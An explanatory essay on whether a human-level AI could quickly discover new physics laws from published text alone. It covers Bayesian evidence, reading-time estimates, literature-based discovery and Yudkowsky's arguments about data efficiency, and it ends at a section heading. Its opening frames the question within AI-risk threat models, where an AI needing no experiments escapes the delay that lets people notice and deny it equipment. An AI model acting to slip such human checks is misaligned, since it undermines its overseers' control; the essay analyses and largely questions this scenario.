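# Could a Human-Level AI Rapidly Discover New Laws of Physics from Internet Text Alone?

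## What exactly is being claimed?

The claim is that an AI system about as able as a good human scientist could quickly work out laws of physics that nobody yet knows, using only text from the internet.

People who study the risks of AI care about this because new science brings new power over the physical world, and experiments slow science down. An AI that needs years of laboratory work before it learns anything new gives people time to notice and to refuse it the equipment. If the answers already lie unnoticed in published papers, that delay disappears. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, science sits near the centre of the danger: much of what makes general intelligence powerful is that science is powerful, and a machine could have all the sciences at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further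 on the matter of evidence. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they argue that a clever enough reasoner can sometimes skip the experiment, because earlier observations already contain the answer. (Whether a catastrophe would require new physics at all is a separate question.)

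### Human-level, internet text, rapidly

A human-level AI is a system about as good as a capable human expert at most intellectual work. The term doesn't specify how fast the system runs, which might be human speed or much faster, or how many copies exist, which might be one or a million. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists these properties separately in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The "powerful AI" he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed and exists in millions of copies. His system is therefore above human level in ability as well as speed and number. The physicist Matthew Schwartz mixed numbers with ability in a talk that Physics World reported. He predicted "10,000 Einsteins a century instead of one", which is a large number of very able humans, but he also suggested that people may be as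 unfit to grasp a theory of everything as cats are to grasp chess. Only a superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, could help with a problem beyond human understanding.

Writers on AI risk mostly have superintelligence in mind. MIRI expects the human-level stage to be brief because it is a narrow range, which a machine could overshoot through speed, mathematical skill or extra hardware. That may well be right, but it leaves open what a human-level system could do, and an argument that works for a superintelligence does not automatically apply to such a system.

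On set problems, the best language models already look like experts. (A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and reason.) Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* ("Will AI achieve a breakthrough in physics?") reports that an OpenAI model solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in classical physics, quantum mechanics and cosmology. Some of its answers differed from the experts' solutions, and when the researchers rechecked, they found small calculation errors in some of their own. Older tests may also have understated what models can do. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that researchers from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found real physics errors in only 12.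 But in all these tests, people had chosen the problems and knew they had answers. The physicist Suvrat Raju, cited by Sky News Arabia, thinks current models lack scientific taste, the ability to choose a question worth investigating. That choice is a large part of a physicist's intellectual work, so a system that cannot make it is below human level in physics, however well it does on exams.

"Internet text" covers papers, books, web pages and the numbers printed in them. It excludes new measurements and archived data, such as the stored collision records of a particle accelerator or the full files of a star catalogue. For example, it includes a table of planetary positions in a journal article but not the telescope images behind the table. The distinction is a little artificial, since anyone can download many of these archives, but it matters because a paper contains only the numbers its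 authors thought worth printing. This limit is also stricter than those most people in this debate assume. Amodei's system can order materials and direct experiments, and the "previous observations" mentioned on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site would presumably include archives.

"Rapidly" is the vaguest word in the claim. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 4 in July 2025, Musk said that it might discover new physics the following year, and "within two years, I'd say almost certainly" (Israel Hayom, 2025). Someone who considers how long fundamental physics has gone without a new law might call twenty years rapid. The timescale depends partly on how fast the AI thinks. Einstein "chewed on relativity for a decade", according to *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, a review of AI's part in physics (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026). At ten times human speed,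 a decade of thought takes a year, and at a hundred times it takes about five weeks. The timescale also depends on what counts as a finished discovery. In one trial described by Sky News Arabia, a researcher let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together. The models finished in hours, but people took weeks just to check the calculations.

### What physicists know and where it runs out

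To count as new, a law has to go beyond the fairly short list of known laws. An AI that reads the internet can look those up, so it does not need to discover them.

Newton's law of gravity (1687) holds that any two masses attract each other with a force F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant that physicists have to measure. Together with his laws of motion, it accounts for falling apples, tides and, very nearly, the orbits of the planets.

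Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the two principles behind Albert Einstein's special relativity (1905): the laws of physics are the same in every uniformly moving frame, and all observers in such frames measure the same speed of light in a vacuum. As a result, observers in relative motion disagree about lengths and times. General relativity (1915) adds gravity. Mass and energy curve space and time, and a freely falling body follows the straightest path that the curvature allows. Where gravity is weak and things move slowly, the theory's predictions are almost identical to Newton's.

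Quantum theory, which physicists worked out mainly in the 1920s, governs light, atoms and everything smaller. It gives probabilities for the results of measurements, and it allows an electron in an atom only certain energies. The Standard Model is the quantum theory of all the known elementary particles and of three forces: electromagnetism, the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together, and the weak force behind some kinds of radioactive decay. It does not include gravity. Physicists assembled the Standard Model in the 1960s and 1970s and found its last missing particle, the Higgs boson, in 2012. They have to measure about twenty of its numbers, including particle masses, because nobody can calculate them from the theory.

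Current physics does not fully explain several well-known observations. Galaxies rotate and bend light as though the universe held about five times as much unseen "dark matter" as ordinary matter, and no particle in the Standard Model has the right properties to be dark matter. Neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with anything, have no mass in the original Standard Model, but experiments around 2000 showed that they change type in flight, which requires mass. Theorists have several mechanisms that would supply this mass, but measurements have not yet shown which is correct. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, which general relativity can accommodate with an extra constant whose value nobody can explain. There is also far more matter than antimatter. Finally, when physicists apply the usual methods of quantum theory to gravity, they get infinities they cannot remove.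 These problems are all described at length in print, so a system confined to text could at least identify what needs explaining.

### Three grades of novelty

"New laws of physics" can mean very different achievements, and the claim is much easier to believe for some of them.

The most modest kind of discovery is a derived result, a new consequence of laws that physicists already accept. In 1916, for example, Karl Schwarzschild used Einstein's equations to work out the gravitational field around a spherical mass. His solution described black holes, although physicists took decades to fully recognize this.

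An effective law is a new regularity in a particular kind of system whose basic laws are already known. One example is Vitaly Ginzburg and Lev Landau's 1950 theory of superconductors, which are materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Physicists knew the quantum rules for electrons but could not derive superconductivity from them. Ginzburg and Landau guessed which variable mattered, wrote down an energy formula that respected the right symmetries, and derived the large-scale behaviour from it. Shalyt and colleagues count the theory among the discoveries that began as a well-educated guess. Other physicists later showed that it works near the temperature at which superconductivity sets in.

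A fundamental law is a basic rule of nature that does not follow from the accepted ones. General relativity was one in 1915. A correct theory of what dark matter is would probably be another.

Shalyt and colleagues use a similar scale, but they sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. This puts the Standard Model in their middle category, alongside Kepler's laws of planetary motion, though by the definitions above it is as fundamental as anything physicists have. They find no discovery by an AI in their top category.

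The claim is strongest for derived results, because the accepted laws are in the text, the rest is reasoning, and another reasoner can check the steps. The case for effective laws is mixed. The basic rules are in print, but somebody usually has to measure the actual material to learn whether a regularity holds, and that measurement may not have been published. People disagree most about fundamental laws. Amodei expects AI to speed up biology enormously but is doubtful about fundamental physics. He writes that today's particle physicists are ingenious and have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them, and he is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Shalyt and colleagues think it is too early to announce the end of theoretical physics, though they allow that the undiscovered theories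 may be too complex, or too hard to test, for anyone.

### Proposing a law, preferring it, establishing it

"Discover" is also ambiguous. It could mean proposing a law, having good reason to prefer it, or establishing it. Proposing a law means stating it precisely enough that consequences follow from it. There is good reason to prefer it when evidence and argument make it more probable than its rivals. A law is established once it has passed more than one kind of test that it could have failed, and physicists can safely build on it.

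General relativity went through these stages at different times. Einstein completed it in November 1915. He already had a reason to prefer it, because the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the sun drifts 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), and the new theory gave the missing amount. This was a retrodiction, meaning that the theory correctly accounted for a measurement made before it existed. The test on new data came three and a half years after the theory was finished, in May 1919, when Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington's expeditions photographed stars near the eclipsed sun to measure how far its gravity bent their light. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site gives the wait as eight years, which fits only if the count starts from 1911, when Einstein published an early prediction of half the correct size.

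Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the wait did science no harm, since careful thinkers could see from Mercury's orbit alone that general relativity was right. They call the rule that only new observations count a "crutch" for people prone to hindsight bias and to cheating. A retrodiction is real evidence and can justify preferring a theory, especially when the theorist has not adjusted the theory to produce it. It is less clear that a retrodiction can establish a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the first GPS satellites carried two clock settings, one with Einstein's correction and one without, and they find this strange so long after the theory was proposed. The engineers evidently wanted more than a good argument before risking an expensive satellite on it.

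Proposing a law of physics is only the first step toward discovering one. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page preprint with a new approach to quantum gravity, which he had developed with extensive help from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory covers empty space without matter, is supposed to give finite answers where the usual calculations give infinities, and reduces to Einstein's equations at low energies. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced, and the mathematician Peter Woit called the whole thing a "publicity stunt". Even if every calculation in it is correct, its agreement with Einstein's equations at low energies is no reason to prefer it, because any serious theory of quantum gravity has to reproduce them there.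 Nobody has tested the theory where its predictions would differ.

### Priors, likelihoods and bits of evidence

There is a standard way to put numbers on a reason to prefer one law to another. A prior is how probable someone judges a hypothesis to be before considering the evidence in question. A likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For two rival hypotheses A and B, Bayes' rule combines them:

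odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

One bit of evidence doubles the odds. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio in brackets, so a ratio of 8 is three bits.

Suppose a physicist puts the odds of a new law over the accepted theory at 1 to 1,000. An experiment then gives a result that had an 80% chance of occurring if the new law is true and a 10% chance if the accepted theory is. The result is 8 times as likely under the new law, which amounts to 3 bits of evidence, so the odds rise to 8 to 1,000. The new law is still less than 1% probable. Seven more bits would bring the odds to 1,024 to 1,000, or about even, and another seven would bring them to roughly 131 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

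Most of the evidence in this example goes into making the law a serious candidate, and relatively little into moving it from even odds to near certainty. The contrast is greater if the law starts at one in a million, when the first step takes about twenty bits and the second about seven. This is the basis of an argument common among AI-risk writers. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an explainer for general readers, argues that becoming confident in a hypothesis often takes little more information than noticing it, and gives general relativity as the example. The arithmetic is sound when evidence brought the hypothesis to notice. But people also think of hypotheses by guessing, and a guess has none of those twenty bits of evidence behind it. As Shalyt and colleagues put it, "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space". The blogger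 titotal raises the same distinction, between having a law on the list and rating it probable, in a critique of Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about how much a mind could infer from very little data.

Priors are a weak spot here because nobody measures them. Two physicists can easily give a theory prior odds that differ by a factor of a thousand if one finds it elegant and the other finds it contrived. The second then needs ten bits of evidence to reach the odds the first started with.

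The likelihoods can also fail to distinguish between theories. Before relativity, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, and they could not explain why experiments failed to detect the earth's motion through it. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink along their direction of travel just enough to hide the effect. Einstein dropped the ether. Asimov Press notes that the two theories at first accounted for the known experiments about equally well. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, or about zero bits of evidence, and repeating the same experiments more precisely would not have changed the odds so long as both theories predicted the same result.

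## What would an AI gain by reading all of physics?

An AI could read the physics literature far faster than any person, and it might notice connections between papers that no one has read together. A rough estimate of the reading time requires only the number of papers, their average length and the AI's reading speed.

### How long the reading takes

Physicists post most of their new papers on arXiv, a free online archive that opened in 1991. By March 12, 2026, it had received 2,980,812 papers in all fields (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026). About 2 million of those had arrived by the end of 2021, including about 1.13 million in physics. Physics made up 37% of new papers in 2021, but computer science was growing faster, so a reasonable guess is that physics made up a third of the 980,000 or so papers added since. That gives about 1.46 million physics papers in March 2026 and roughly 1.5 million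 by October.

The average arXiv paper has about 8,000 words, so the physics papers contain about 12 billion words. At around 250 words a minute, an adult's pace for ordinary prose, reading them all would take 800,000 hours, or about 91 years without a break. Someone reading full-time, 2,000 hours a year, would need 400 years. A single reader would never finish, because physicists add nearly 80,000 papers a year, which take more than four years to read nonstop. A thousand copies of an AI reading nonstop at the same speed would finish the existing papers in about 33 days.

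The archive lacks textbooks, most papers from before 1991 and whatever authors chose not to post. But even if the full physics literature were three times as large as the archive, a thousand copies of the AI would finish reading it in about a hundred days.

Understanding a paper takes much longer than reading it. At 250 words a minute, a typical paper takes 32 minutes to read. To check whether it is right, a physicist has to redo the derivations and look up the earlier results it relies on, which can easily take a day. If every paper took eight hours, the total would be 12 million hours. A thousand copies of the AI would need about 500 days, which is still fast by the standards of physics.

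The copies also have to pool what they learn. Suppose a new idea depends on two papers. If a thousand copies divide the archive at random, the chance that the same copy reads both is about 1 in 1,000. Sorting the papers by subject would help with pairs from the same field, but human specialists are already likely to find those. For pairs from distant fields, the copies would have to exchange notes, and a copy writing a summary can't predict which minor detail will matter to a copy working on something else.

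Current language models read much faster than 250 words a minute. They process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The archive's 12 billion words come to about 16 billion tokens, or somewhat more because equations break into many small pieces. On data-centre hardware, a model can read thousands of tokens a second. At 5,000 a second, one model would read the archive in about 37 days, and a thousand copies sharing the work would finish in under an hour.

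Much of this reading has already happened. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as much text as all the physics on arXiv. Training also removes part of the pooling problem, since every copy starts with whatever the model learned from the whole collection. But a trained model doesn't store the text word for word, and it often loses the exact numbers. To work from the actual text, it needs the papers in its context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A window of a million tokens holds about 90 of the 1.5 million papers.

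### Fish oil and cold fingers

The best-known case of a discovery made by reading comes from medicine. In 1986 Don Swanson, who worked at a graduate library school, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. In this condition, cold narrows the small blood vessels in the fingers until the fingers turn white and numb.

Swanson inferred that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome by combining two sets of papers. The first set, 25 articles, reported that eating fish oil makes people's blood less viscous, their platelets less likely to clump together and their blood vessels less prone to tighten. The second set, 34 articles, reported that Raynaud's patients tend to have overly viscous blood and platelets that clump too easily, and indicated that reducing the viscosity and clumping might relieve the condition. The two sets did not cite each other, and nobody had published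 the conclusion. If A causes B, and B relieves C, then A might relieve C. Information scientists now call this kind of work literature-based discovery.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then tested the idea in 32 patients, randomly assigned to take fish oil or olive oil capsules. They cooled the patients' hands in water and timed how long an attack took to begin. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), they reported that the median time in the fish-oil group rose from 31 minutes to 46 after six weeks. Some patients had primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease. Among those who had an attack in the first test, five of the 11 taking fish oil had none at a later visit, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil.

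These are small numbers, and the result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The treatment also didn't help patients with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease such as scleroderma. Swanson had cited an early summary of the trial as support for his method, and it did support the method for primary Raynaud's. But the results for secondary patients show how this type of argument can fail even when each half is sound. The change in the blood may be too small to matter, or a particular patient's attacks may have some other cause. Swanson's reading gave doctors a good reason to run the trial, which they needed to find out which patients benefited.

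An AI that had read all of physics might find pairs of published results that together imply a third. Combining them could well produce derived results and effective laws, but it would produce a fundamental law only if all the parts of that law were already in print.

### Predicting materials from word statistics

Swanson understood what he was reading. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues asked how much a computer could extract from papers without understanding any chemistry.

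They collected about 3.3 million abstracts (the summaries at the top of papers) published between 1922 and 2018, and ran the Word2vec algorithm on them. Word2vec assigns each word a list of numbers, in this case 200 of them, and adjusts the numbers until they predict well which other words appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. For example, the words nearest to LiCoO₂, a material in lithium-ion batteries, were the formulas of other battery materials. The researchers gave the program no chemical information, but the lists for the elements roughly reproduced the arrangement of the periodic table.

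They then looked for new thermoelectrics, materials that turn heat into electricity. They took 7,663 compounds that had never shared an abstract with any word for thermoelectric behaviour, and ranked them by how closely their lists matched the list for "thermoelectric". One high-ranking compound, CsAgGa₂Se₄, often appeared near words such as "chalcogenide" (a compound of sulfur, selenium or tellurium) and "band gap" (a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have). These words also appear in papers about thermoelectrics, since many good thermoelectrics are chalcogenides and most have a band gap.

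Tshitoyan and colleagues first checked the ranking against existing quantum calculations of each compound's power factor, a measure of how much electrical power it can generate from a temperature difference. The top ten candidates averaged 40.8 in the usual units, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics. The researchers then compared the ranking with laboratory measurements of 83 materials. The word-based ranking matched the measured power factors better than the quantum calculations did, with a correlation of 59% compared with 31%.

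For the third check, they retrained the program on abstracts published before each year from 2001 to 2018 and counted how many of its top 50 candidates later appeared in papers on thermoelectrics. On average, these candidates were eight times as likely to appear in such papers within five years as randomly chosen compounds that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. Compared with compounds that have a band gap, a fairer baseline, they were three times as likely to appear. Using only abstracts from before 2009, the program ranked CuGaTe₂ in its top five. Researchers reported this compound in 2012, and it is among the best thermoelectrics known.

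The eightfold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a candidate counted as a success if somebody later studied it as a thermoelectric, whether or not it worked well. The program may have succeeded partly by predicting what materials scientists would try next. The other two checks are better evidence that it had learned something about the materials themselves. But it produced only a list of compounds worth testing, with no equation or explanation of why one compound would do better than another. The study shows that published text contains useful information that nobody has extracted, but finding such information falls short of discovering a law of physics.

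### Why haven't language models made more connections?

If a simple program could do this in 2019, much larger models ought to do a lot better. But Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who told a scientist he was interviewing that language models have memorized practically all of human knowledge, yet none had made a discovery by spotting a new link. He said a moderately intelligent person who remembered that much would notice that two diseases share a symptom and that a drug for one might treat the other.

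Patel's claim is too strong as of 2026, when IO+ published a list of breakthroughs that AI had helped make. But a weaker version of the puzzle remains, because AI has still contributed to few discoveries relative to how much it has read.

On Marginal Revolution, the post's author recalled a quip from 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven’t asked them", but was less sure of this by 2025. A failure to ask can't be the whole explanation, since people have asked the models a great many questions. But a user has to suspect a connection before asking about it, and a doctor in 1985 who asked a chatbot about Raynaud's would have had no reason to mention fish.

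J Bostock, replying to kavya on the forum LessWrong, suggested a mechanical reason why a model might not connect facts it has learned. A model might learn from one set of texts that A leads to B and from another that B leads to C, but it can combine the two only if both come up while it is working on the same piece of text. Even then, it won't remember the conclusion and has to work it out again each time.

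The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, in *LLM Daydreaming*, thinks models lack two things human researchers have. The first is continual learning. Companies usually stop changing a model once they release it, so it learns nothing lasting from its own work. Gwern knows of no one who produced a major new idea while unable to form new memories. The second is thinking in the background. A language model works only when somebody gives it a task, but people keep processing old facts while they walk or sleep and occasionally find a connection between two of them.

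Gwern proposes a fix that he calls a day-dreaming loop. A program picks two items at random from a store of knowledge and prompts a model to find a connection that isn't obvious. It then prompts a model to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness, and saves the good ideas for use in later pairings. The process is expensive because almost no pairs yield a useful idea. Gwern estimates that it would take roughly twenty units of background search, at most, for every unit of useful work, and he doubts that many customers would pay for it.

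Checking every pair of physics papers for connections would be a large but possibly feasible task. A collection of n papers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 1.1 trillion for 1.5 million papers. If a million copies of a model each checked one pair per second, they would finish in 13 days. At a minute per pair, which is more realistic, they would need about two years. An AI company could shorten this considerably by discarding unpromising pairs early, but it might discard the most surprising connections.

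Getting good ideas out of each pair is harder. The software developer Sean Goedecke had been trying to build something similar with models from around 2025, including OpenAI's o3, and found that simply giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked poorly. Scoring the ideas is also difficult. Gwern relies on good ideas often being easier to recognise than to have. This holds for a proof or a calculation, because a reader can check the steps. But a model scoring a guess about nature can draw only on the same papers as the model that made the guess.

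Later results only partly fit Gwern's account. GPT-6 Astra helped Chandrasekaran with his theory of quantum gravity, so a model doesn't need to daydream to contribute to original work. But a human physicist was involved throughout and could do the background thinking himself. Nobody gave ChatGPT and Claude the idea for the high-energy physics paper they drafted together, which counts against the view that models can produce something new only if someone gives them the question, though it is less clear whether the paper was worth writing.

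Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks current AI models have trouble asking new questions. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls that he was an excellent student who could predict what examiners would ask, but then became a mediocre researcher whose ideas were all already in books. He thinks current models resemble him at that stage. They fill in the gaps between things people already know, which he calls "manifold filling", and they are too agreeable to suggest that the textbooks are wrong. Copernicus put the sun at the centre, contradicting almost everything he had read. The AI benchmarks that Wolf mentions, by contrast, consist of hard questions with known answers. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 he was making the same argument with the board game Go, saying that playing it brilliantly is impressive but inventing such a game is a bigger challenge.

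So far the evidence from physics is consistent with Wolf's view. Quantum gravity was an open problem long before Chandrasekaran and GPT-6 Astra worked on it, and Shalyt and colleagues found no AI discovery at the level of a new mathematical framework. But the absence of a Copernicus-level breakthrough by an AI is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Wolf himself estimates that all of science produces one or two a year. Nearly all of the millions of working scientists will never make one, and people don't conclude from this that those scientists are incapable of original thought.

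Wolf's argument also doesn't explain the shortage of small discoveries, which is what Patel was asking about. Swanson believed both sets of papers and drew the obvious conclusion, without challenging any textbook. Wolf thinks models are good at this kind of gap-filling, so if they rarely do it unprompted, Gwern's explanation seems better. It is also more encouraging for anyone hoping to get discoveries from text, because a company could fix the problem by paying for more search.

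Another reason may be that few people follow up the suggestions. A model can list a hundred plausible links between drugs and diseases, but testing each one requires something like the Albany trial, with patients, placebos and 17 weeks of visits. Some correct suggestions may already be in old chat logs, among thousands of wrong ones.

### What extra speed multiplies

An AI that reads and thinks quickly can do more of any work that needs only the text. It can try more combinations of ideas, work out more consequences of the accepted laws, and recheck more old calculations than any group of referees could. But a thousand copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so their agreement that a calculation is correct is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand independent physicists.

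Combining published measurements can produce evidence that no single paper contains. If n experiments measure the same quantity with equal, independent random errors, averaging their results divides the error by √n. Averaging a hundred weak measurements scattered through the literature could therefore give a result ten times as precise as any one of them. Physicists already do this for the quantities they care about most, but an AI could do it for thousands of others whose measurements nobody has had time to collect. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the experiments share, such as a mistake in a standard calibration method.

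Reading faster does not add observations. A million copies of an AI reading about a galaxy's rotation would all have the same published measurements, and a result that appears in 500 papers is still one result. If two theories of dark matter predict the same values for everything in print, more reading cannot provide evidence for one over the other. The economics writer Noah Smith is optimistic about AI in science and expects it to find patterns too complicated for people to grasp. But in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*, he bets that where data is sparse, AI will struggle as humans do to get beyond conjectures and ideas for collecting more data. Those ideas could be valuable, since a fast reader might find a cheap measurement for which two theories predict different results, but somebody would still have to make that measurement.

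## How little evidence could reveal a law of nature?

An AI gains no new observations by reading faster, but perhaps it would not need many. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they see, and that a much better reasoner could work out, from a few frames of video, theories that took physicists centuries to develop. If he is right, published papers may contain unnoticed evidence for new laws.

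### A message in the stars

The best-known version of his argument is the story *That Alien Message*, set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star each second, and people read each change as a bit. The changes stop after about seven weeks, leaving 4,194,304 bits, which people arrange in a grid.

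Physicists study the grid for ten years and arrive at two leading theories. In one, the grid is a flat picture of objects in five-dimensional space. In the other, it comes from a cellular automaton, a program that updates the cells of a grid by a fixed rule. Then a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the main automaton theories. The third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects' motion is changing, so the physicists have to revise their equations. After that they learn little more because each new grid looks much as they expect, though millennia later people work out that the senders are trying to teach them to say "rock".

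Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a webcam would invent general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. Three frames is the minimum for seeing acceleration, since two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed has changed. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

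The argument assumes that the laws of physics are short. A comment under titotal's 2023 essay *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* attributes to Yudkowsky an estimate of about 500 bits, or roughly 60 characters of plain text. The argument also holds that each observation can eliminate many rival laws. According to Yudkowsky, one new bit can remove, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 500 perfectly informative bits would single out a 500-bit law, and one uncompressed frame from a basic webcam (640 by 480 pixels, 24 bits each) has about 7.4 million bits. The last part of the argument is that people waste evidence. In *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky writes that human minds are so noisy that they need orders of magnitude more evidence to recover after going wrong, and that academia is slower still.

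The same essay describes a route from the apple to relativity. The reasoner sees that the distance fallen grows as the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It notices that Newton's gravity acts at a distance, looks for a theory in which influences travel from place to place, and tries one with a maximum speed. It then considers that general relativity "might be worth testing". Only the first step uses the apple. The rest depend on a preference for certain kinds of law, which the reasoner has to get from somewhere else.

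### Was Einstein entitled to be so sure?

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) is about how much evidence it takes to think of the right theory in the first place. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse measurements contradicted general relativity. Einstein replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

Suppose there are 100 million possible theories, all equally probable at the start. Raising the correct one above 50% takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a wrong theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of passing provides about 20 bits, which still leaves about a hundred wrong theories. Yudkowsky argues that a hunch can't replace this evidence, because a hunch is also a process in a brain and needs evidence to work on. Near certainty takes only a few more bits, so he thinks it would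 be an odd coincidence if Einstein's reading had given him just enough evidence to pick out general relativity. He concludes that Einstein probably had far more than he needed, which justified his confidence.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, and that Einstein could have been one of the lucky ones. By the essay's own numbers, a hundred or so theories survive the 20-bit test. If a hundred equally confident physicists each adopt a different one, one of them will very likely be right and become famous, even though the evidence justified only about 1% confidence.

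Yudkowsky partly accepts this in *Einstein's Speed*. He warns that people remember whoever made a discovery first on the least evidence and forget the others who tried, but he thinks chance can't explain someone who succeeded several times in a row. That reply is fair but incomplete, because Einstein also spent most of his last thirty years on a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism that never worked.

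In a 2011 LessWrong discussion, *Seq Rerun: Einstein's Arrogance*, the user MinibearRex also objects that the argument breaks a rule Yudkowsky himself teaches, the conservation of expected evidence. Anyone who expects future evidence to strengthen a belief should already hold it more strongly. So a physicist who has properly weighed part of the evidence and raised the probability of general relativity to 55% can't assume that the rest will raise it further. The remaining evidence could move the probability either way, and on average it will leave it at 55%.

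An AI needs at least about 27 bits of relevant evidence to pick a new law out of 100 million candidates, other than by luck. We can't determine whether the published literature contains those bits for any undiscovered law just by counting hypotheses.

### Solomonoff induction

When Yudkowsky says that people use data inefficiently, he is comparing them with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the data and gives each one a starting weight:

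weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so shorter programs start with a large advantage. The method then discards each program whose output doesn't match the data so far. To predict the next bit, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that output 1 with the total weight of those that output 0. The initial programs cover every law that a computer can simulate, including general relativity.

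If a 500-bit program generates the data, the method is guaranteed to make at most 500 mistakes, however long the data continue. That program has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the method never discards it. The total weight of all programs starts at 1 or less, because no valid program is allowed to be the beginning of another. Each time the method predicts the next bit wrongly, the programs that were wrong hold at least half of the remaining weight, and the method discards them all. The total can't fall below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so this can happen at most 500 times. A similar guarantee covers data with random noise.

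This result limits the total number of mistakes but not when they happen, so the last one could come after a billion years of video. It also covers only prediction. A program with the wrong laws that outputs the right pixels never loses any weight, so the method may keep dividing weight between the true laws and false ones that predict the same video.

Another difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and nobody has shown that one language is the correct one for judging laws of nature. The choice of language makes little difference over an endless stream of data, but it can decide the result when there are only three frames, because a change of 100 bits in the relative lengths of two theories changes their odds by a factor of about 10³⁰.

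No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because some programs run forever without producing their next bit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A real machine has to cut programs off at some point, and it has no way to compute how much weight belongs to those that would eventually have produced a bit. Even an approximation that tried every program would be impractical for long programs. There are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits. A million computers that each tested a billion programs a second would test about 3 × 10²² in a year, enough to cover programs about 74 bits long.

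In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky calls Solomonoff induction a formalism and doesn't suggest that anyone could build a machine that performs it. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to using its data efficiently. He concludes from the formalism that the theoretical limit lies far above human performance. That is true, but it doesn't show that a physically possible machine could get near the limit.

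### What three frames of an apple contain

An apple that falls 1 metre from rest reaches a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × 1), or about 4.4 metres per second. Relativistic corrections to its motion are of order v²/c², where v is the apple's speed and c is the speed of light. This is about 2 parts in 10¹⁶, or roughly an eighth of the width of a proton over the 1-metre fall.

A webcam can measure the apple's position to perhaps 1 part in 1,000, or about a millimetre, and the correction is nearly five trillion times smaller than that. If the camera's errors are random and follow a bell curve, each frame provides on average about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ bits of evidence for distinguishing Newton's theory from Einstein's. At 30 frames a second, collecting a single bit would take about two million times the age of the universe, even if every frame caught the apple at the end of its fall. In practice the AI couldn't collect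 even that bit, because it doesn't know the strength of gravity in advance. It has to estimate it from the same video, and a tiny adjustment to the estimate would hide the difference between the theories.

The frames can't show that gravity weakens with distance. Over a metre near the ground, gravity changes by about 3 parts in 10 million, which is about 3,000 times too small for the camera to detect. Newton's law, general relativity and the rule "everything accelerates downward at 9.8 metres per second squared" all fit the video equally well. The likelihood ratios are almost exactly 1, so any preference among the three comes from the prior.

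### What titotal objected to

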